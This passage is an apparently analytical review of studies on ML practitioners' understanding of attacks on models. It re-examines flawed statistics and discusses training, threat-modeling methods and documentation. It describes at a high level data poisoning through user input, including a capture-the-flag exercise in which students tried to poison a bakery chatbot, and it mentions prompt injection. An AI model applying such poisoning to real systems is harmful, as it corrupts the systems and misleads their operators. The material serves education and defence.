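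Respondents who designed their own models or tools also scored higher than those who mainly applied existing ones (*p* = 0.018). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who designed models or tools would have the higher score about two times in three. Neither company size nor working with personal data had a significant effect.

Bieringer and colleagues based their conclusion about training mainly on two people. P9 reported no training in security or AML but correctly described model extraction, while P12 had completed lectures on AML and thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud. These two cases show that lectures are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding attacks, but not that lectures don't help on average. If understanding rose with training as strongly as awareness rose with experience in the other study, a sample of 14 people would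 show a statistically significant correlation only about one time in four.

The published table of participants hints that experience matters for understanding as well. P9 had worked in the profession for nine years and P12 for less than a year and a half. The four participants whom Bieringer and colleagues quote as turning an attack on a model into an ordinary IT attack (P11, P12, P18 and P20) had all worked for 18 months or less. Of the other ten who returned the questionnaire, only one had so little experience. If the four had been a random selection from the 14, the chance that all of them would come from the five least experienced would be

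C(5, 4) / C(14, 4) = 5 / 1001 ≈ 0.005.

That calculation makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because it tests a pattern that was already visible in the table, the researchers chose the quotations as examples, and two of the four were colleagues. Experience doesn't guarantee a fuller picture of attacks either. P08, the manager in the study by Mink and colleagues who trusted the security team to protect the models, had seven years of experience.

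The link between knowledge and concern could run in either direction. A course on AML may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to take the course. Grosse and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell these apart. They also found that women rated two of five attacks as significantly less important than men did, though only about 20 women took part.

### Does a security background make people more concerned?

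The result from Kakkad and colleagues is the most recent of the four, but it doesn't hold when the arithmetic is checked. They tested whether each of six kinds of background was associated with "concern for AML threats". But the answers they analysed, from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant", came from a question about how relevant security is to machine learning. Someone can think security is highly relevant without being worried about any attack.

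For education in security, the 12 answers were:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security education | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No security education | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. It takes the totals as given and asks how often chance alone would distribute the answers at least this unevenly. The chance of getting exactly this table is

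C(4, 1) × C(7, 6) × C(1, 0) / C(12, 7) = 28 / 792 ≈ 0.035.

Kakkad and colleagues report this number as the test's result and, because it is below 0.05, conclude that there is a correlation. But a *p*-value also has to include every other table that is at least as unlikely. Three others are, with 21, 7 and 1 arrangements, so the *p*-value is

(28 + 21 + 7 + 1) / 792 ≈ 0.07.

The distinction matters because any single outcome can be improbable. Exactly 50 heads is the least suspicious result of 100 coin tosses, but its probability is only 8%.

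The same mistake affects all six tests. Four of the printed values also don't match the formulas next to them. For work experience in machine learning, the value is right and the formula is wrong. In the other three cases, the formula is right and the value is wrong:

| Background | Printed value | Recalculated from the answers | Full *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, work experience | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
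| Machine learning, work experience | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Privacy, work experience | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Security, education | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine learning, education | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Privacy, education | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

Running six tests also requires a stricter threshold than running one. If no background mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.0083. Of the printed values, only the 0.001 for privacy education would pass, and it is an arithmetic error.

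The paper's summary table gives only question numbers, so the two privacy results are easy to mix up. According to the questionnaire, question 3 is about work experience in privacy and question 6 is about education, so the table and the text agree that only education mattered. Correcting the arithmetic reverses this, and the full test removes both effects. The labels may also be wrong, because the calculation for machine learning education has the number of a question about neural networks. The researchers may have swapped it with the calculation for privacy education.

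Even if the difference for security education were real, it would not clearly support the paper's conclusion that people with this background are more likely to think about security in machine learning. Only one of the seven people with security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without it. Twelve answers are too few to rule out an effect of either background, but they give no good evidence of one.

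### Sector, or contact with attackers?

People in some fields have more reason to think about attackers. In interviews by Mink and colleagues, only P07, a data scientist who worked for a defence intelligence agency, recalled a task that explicitly included AML. "[AML] concerns us, because we see it all the time," P07 said, adding that it "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers". P07's clients often didn't ask for protection against such attacks, so the team insisted on including it.

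But another participant, P13, had worked on radar for a defence contractor and still considered computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields. P07 differed in having regular contact with attacks and with people who understood them. P07 was the only one of the 21 participants who had colleagues they described as "cybersecurity ML experts". P07 estimated that a proper defence takes three or four very expensive specialists, which few small companies could afford.

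The cybersecurity workers interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues differed in a similar way. P10, who had found criminals exploiting gaps in AI systems, said the company designed its system with the standard attacks in mind. P4 couldn't yet imagine how evasion "can be applied for real life". If contact with attackers matters more than the sector, a company could give its engineers some of that contact, for instance by showing them how users have tried to get around the filter. However, two pairs of people are weak evidence that contact matters more, and Grosse and colleagues found in their larger sample that concern about some attacks varied with an organisation's field.

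The law also influences what practitioners pay attention to. Three participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, before the interviewers had described membership inference. P6 said that because of the GDPR "we cannot just ignore the security aspects". The researchers suggest that legislation could raise awareness of attacks on models.

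The GDPR seems so far to have mainly affected how practitioners handle data. Boenisch and colleagues asked the 64 respondents who worked in the EU what the law had changed, and most reported no change in their machine learning work. Those who described changes mentioned safer storage, anonymisation and more documentation. One wrote that the law mattered more for collecting data "than the training phase or ML model development", and another had just "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. If the law leads people to think of security as protecting stored data, it may even reinforce the idea that an attacker has to get into the storage.

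### Where practitioners hear about attacks

Most practitioners learn what their job requires, which rarely includes attacks on models. Mink and colleagues found that people learned new things mainly for a project, compulsory training or a degree. P10, a research scientist, said there was so much to know that "it's a coincidence what you come across" and what you don't.

Compulsory security training covered passwords, phishing and access to data. P03 recalled advice not to leave a password on a sticky note. P15, the engineer who thought adversarial examples could happen only on the company's backend, had obtained certificates "to convince the big clients that you are really data privacy oriented". No participant had learned about AML in such a course. This may help explain why practitioners mix attacks on models with ordinary IT security, which is what their training covered.

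Participants who had heard of AML mostly knew it from research papers or from entertainment:

- **Papers** were hard to use. P20 had no time to read them all, and P02 had to read one three or four times to follow it. P03 found that they rarely explained what a technique would mean in practice. P07 guessed that one in ten practitioners could read them.
- **Podcasts, blogs and social media** reached people who weren't looking for the subject, but gave little detail. P08 had learned about AML from podcasts that dealt more with "the hacker-side or breaching-side" than with models, and no participant reported going on from a blog post to study the subject properly.
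- **University courses** had covered AML for only three participants, all in master's programmes. Two of the courses consisted largely of reading papers, and the third had two or three lectures on data privacy.
- **Online courses, colleagues and company events** taught nobody about AML, although participants relied on all three for other topics. P03 said that most data scientists get their new information from conferences their company pays for.

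Boenisch and colleagues collected quite different answers. Of their 83 respondents, 61 said they had built their knowledge of machine learning security and privacy through practice, 56 through self-study, 30 in workshops and 25 at university. The question covered security and privacy in general, though, and people can learn a lot about access control through practice without encountering an adversarial example. Respondents who had used more of these sources tended to have higher awareness scores, but the researchers couldn't determine what any one source contributed.

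Kakkad and colleagues asked their 12 professionals how they kept up with threats to machine learning. Seven did so actively, mostly for professional growth. The most popular sources were X and LinkedIn. Only one mentioned research papers, which came from a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. This sounds much like the informal learning described in the earlier interviews, although most of these 12 had worked in security.

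### What a conversation can change

After the recording ended, some participants told Bieringer and colleagues that the interview had made them more aware of adversarial machine learning, and many asked how to defend against specific attacks. The questions are better evidence of a change than the remarks about awareness, because people who only want to be polite don't usually ask for technical advice. But the researchers didn't check whether participants understood the attacks any better afterward, or still thought about them a month later.

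Mink and colleagues came closer to observing a change in understanding. Some participants formed misconceptions after a short explanation of AML, and a detailed discussion then cleared them up. The interviewers could hear this happen, which isn't possible in a survey. The researchers don't report how many people this affected, and the interviews ended soon afterwards.

Their observation suggests that a short explanation can raise awareness without improving understanding. Suppose the marketplace emails its engineers, "Attackers can change a model's inputs to make it fail." An engineer who calls the stored test photos "inputs" may conclude that attackers could alter those files, and ask for better encryption. Someone would have to talk to the engineer to notice the mistake.

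Participants also reacted differently to the same explanation. P14, an engineer who classified oil and gas reserves, told Mink and colleagues that the subject was important and it might be worth finding courses on it. Others felt the subject was outside their expertise and didn't want to learn more.

### Poisoning a bakery chatbot

People might understand an attack better after carrying it out. Kakkad and colleagues tried this with two capture-the-flag exercises involving an invented bakery. In this kind of exercise, the player solves a security problem to reveal a hidden text, the "flag".

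In the easier exercise, a model started with no training data and retrained every time the player typed a sentence. The player had to teach it to recognise six product categories with more than 80% confidence each. In the harder one, the bakery's website had a chatbot that took orders and learned from its conversations. The player knew the training data and had to feed the chatbot misleading messages until it mistook the best-selling cookie for another product. This attack poisons the model through ordinary user input, much like the false reports on the marketplace.

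Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University took part for $50 each. The researchers had advertised for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and ten of the students specialised in information security but only two in artificial intelligence. The students had 15 minutes for each exercise. Twelve solved the easier one, but nobody poisoned the chatbot.

The students also rated four statements before and after the exercises. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought that capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about subjects like machine learning. Their interest in machine learning stayed the same, and they became slightly less enthusiastic about using such exercises to learn security.

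These ratings are opinions. The change in how students rated the statement about machine learning and security is encouraging, since several practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues assumed that the two were unrelated. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the change may come from students guessing what the researchers hoped to hear.

The number of flags measures performance, which isn't the same as understanding either. A student may have understood how the chatbot learned but run out of time before finding the right messages. About half thought 15 minutes was enough for the harder exercise, so time probably wasn't the only difficulty. The easier exercise, which most students solved, involved no attack, but it let them see a model change in response to what a user typed. Some practitioners leave this link, the arrow from user to training data, out of their drawings. The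 researchers could have checked whether the students understood it by asking them to explain how a stranger might change a model's behaviour.

The paper also reports a correlation between students' fields of study and their preference for such exercises, with a value of 0.006. This is again the probability of a single table, and the full test gives about 0.07. In any case, students' preference for a format is weak evidence of how well they learn from it.

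### Three methods for finding threats

Companies can also change what their engineers consider by giving them a method. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested this idea, in part, on the small company whose language models read customers' emails and write market reports. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers down to eight methods for systems with AI, and chose three:

- **AIaaS**, which lists threats to a system's data, model, environment and processes
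- **ADMIn**, which organises attacks by whether they target the data set, the model or the input
- **ThreatFinderAI**, a software tool that adds parts such as prompts and trained models to a data-flow diagram and draws on existing catalogues of attacks

The researchers applied the methods themselves. The company's system had ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, but the researchers examined only the parts that involved language models. They compared the threats each method found with a list from OWASP, a software security organisation, of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Nine of the ten risks applied to this system.

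AIaaS covered three of the nine risks: leaks of sensitive information, poisoning, and excessive use of computing resources. It did not cover prompt injection, although the system reads attachments from outsiders. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same three risks and prompt injection. None of the methods covered the other five, which include flaws in components from other suppliers and giving a model too much freedom to act. An engineer who relied on one of these methods would have a longer list of attacks in mind, but might believe that the list was complete.

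In this comparison, researchers used the methods, and the practitioners' view comes from the seven developers who had read the report by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. The developers rated each method on seven qualities, such as whether it identified important threats and how much effort it would take, using a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". ThreatFinderAI had the highest average for every quality. ADMIn came last for finding important threats, pointing out threats the team would have missed, suggesting clear remedies and fitting into the team's work. All three methods received their lowest scores for threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting a model's answers too much.

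The ratings aren't independent of the researchers' own assessment, because the report the developers read included the comparison with OWASP's list. Developers who had just read that ThreatFinderAI covered more than AIaaS would probably rate it higher. None of the seven developers had used any of the methods, so their views on effort are guesses.

Their comments are more informative. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of data leaks through cloud interfaces, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own." This suggests that at least one person learned something new from the report, although the developer said so only after reading it. The researchers could have asked the seven to list threats to their own system before reading the report and again some weeks later.

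### Training, checklists and documentation

All of these teams recommend training, and the evidence suggests which kinds are likely to help. Mink and colleagues want universities to cover attacks on models in introductory courses, since many practitioners never take a master's degree. They also want learning materials to state clearly when an attack is possible and which defences work against it. Such materials would address the misconceptions they observed, whereas another podcast about a spectacular attack would mostly raise awareness and concern.

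They also propose "champions", members of a machine learning team who take an interest in security and encourage their colleagues to do the same. A champion could have the detailed conversations that corrected participants' mistakes, and would cost less than the specialists P07 described. However, the evidence for champions comes from ordinary software development, and Mink and colleagues concede that a champion may not know enough to build a defence. A champion who mistakenly believes that attackers need backend access would also spread that belief.

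The developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted help that fits into their routine: templates, a short training session, clear responsibilities and integration with their task-tracking software. Boenisch and colleagues recommend working code examples, because developers tend to copy them closely. Such aids can improve protection even if nobody's mental model changes. A checklist with the question "Can outsiders influence the training labels?" would lead the marketplace's engineers to the report button even if they had never heard of poisoning.

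Bieringer and colleagues suggest that tools for assessing a system should either require separate checks for attacks on models and for conventional attacks, or offer measures that cover both. Separate checks would catch cases where an engineer encrypts the database and assumes nothing more is needed. They also stress that guidance needs the right level of detail, since some of their participants thought at a level close to code and others thought about whole systems.

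Appel's 2025 paper argues that the documentation for machine learning models should cover security. The marketplace's documentation could state in one line that the training labels come from user reports and that staff check 4% of them. The customer service team would then know why a green sticker matters, and a new engineer would not have to work out the connection alone, provided they read the documentation.
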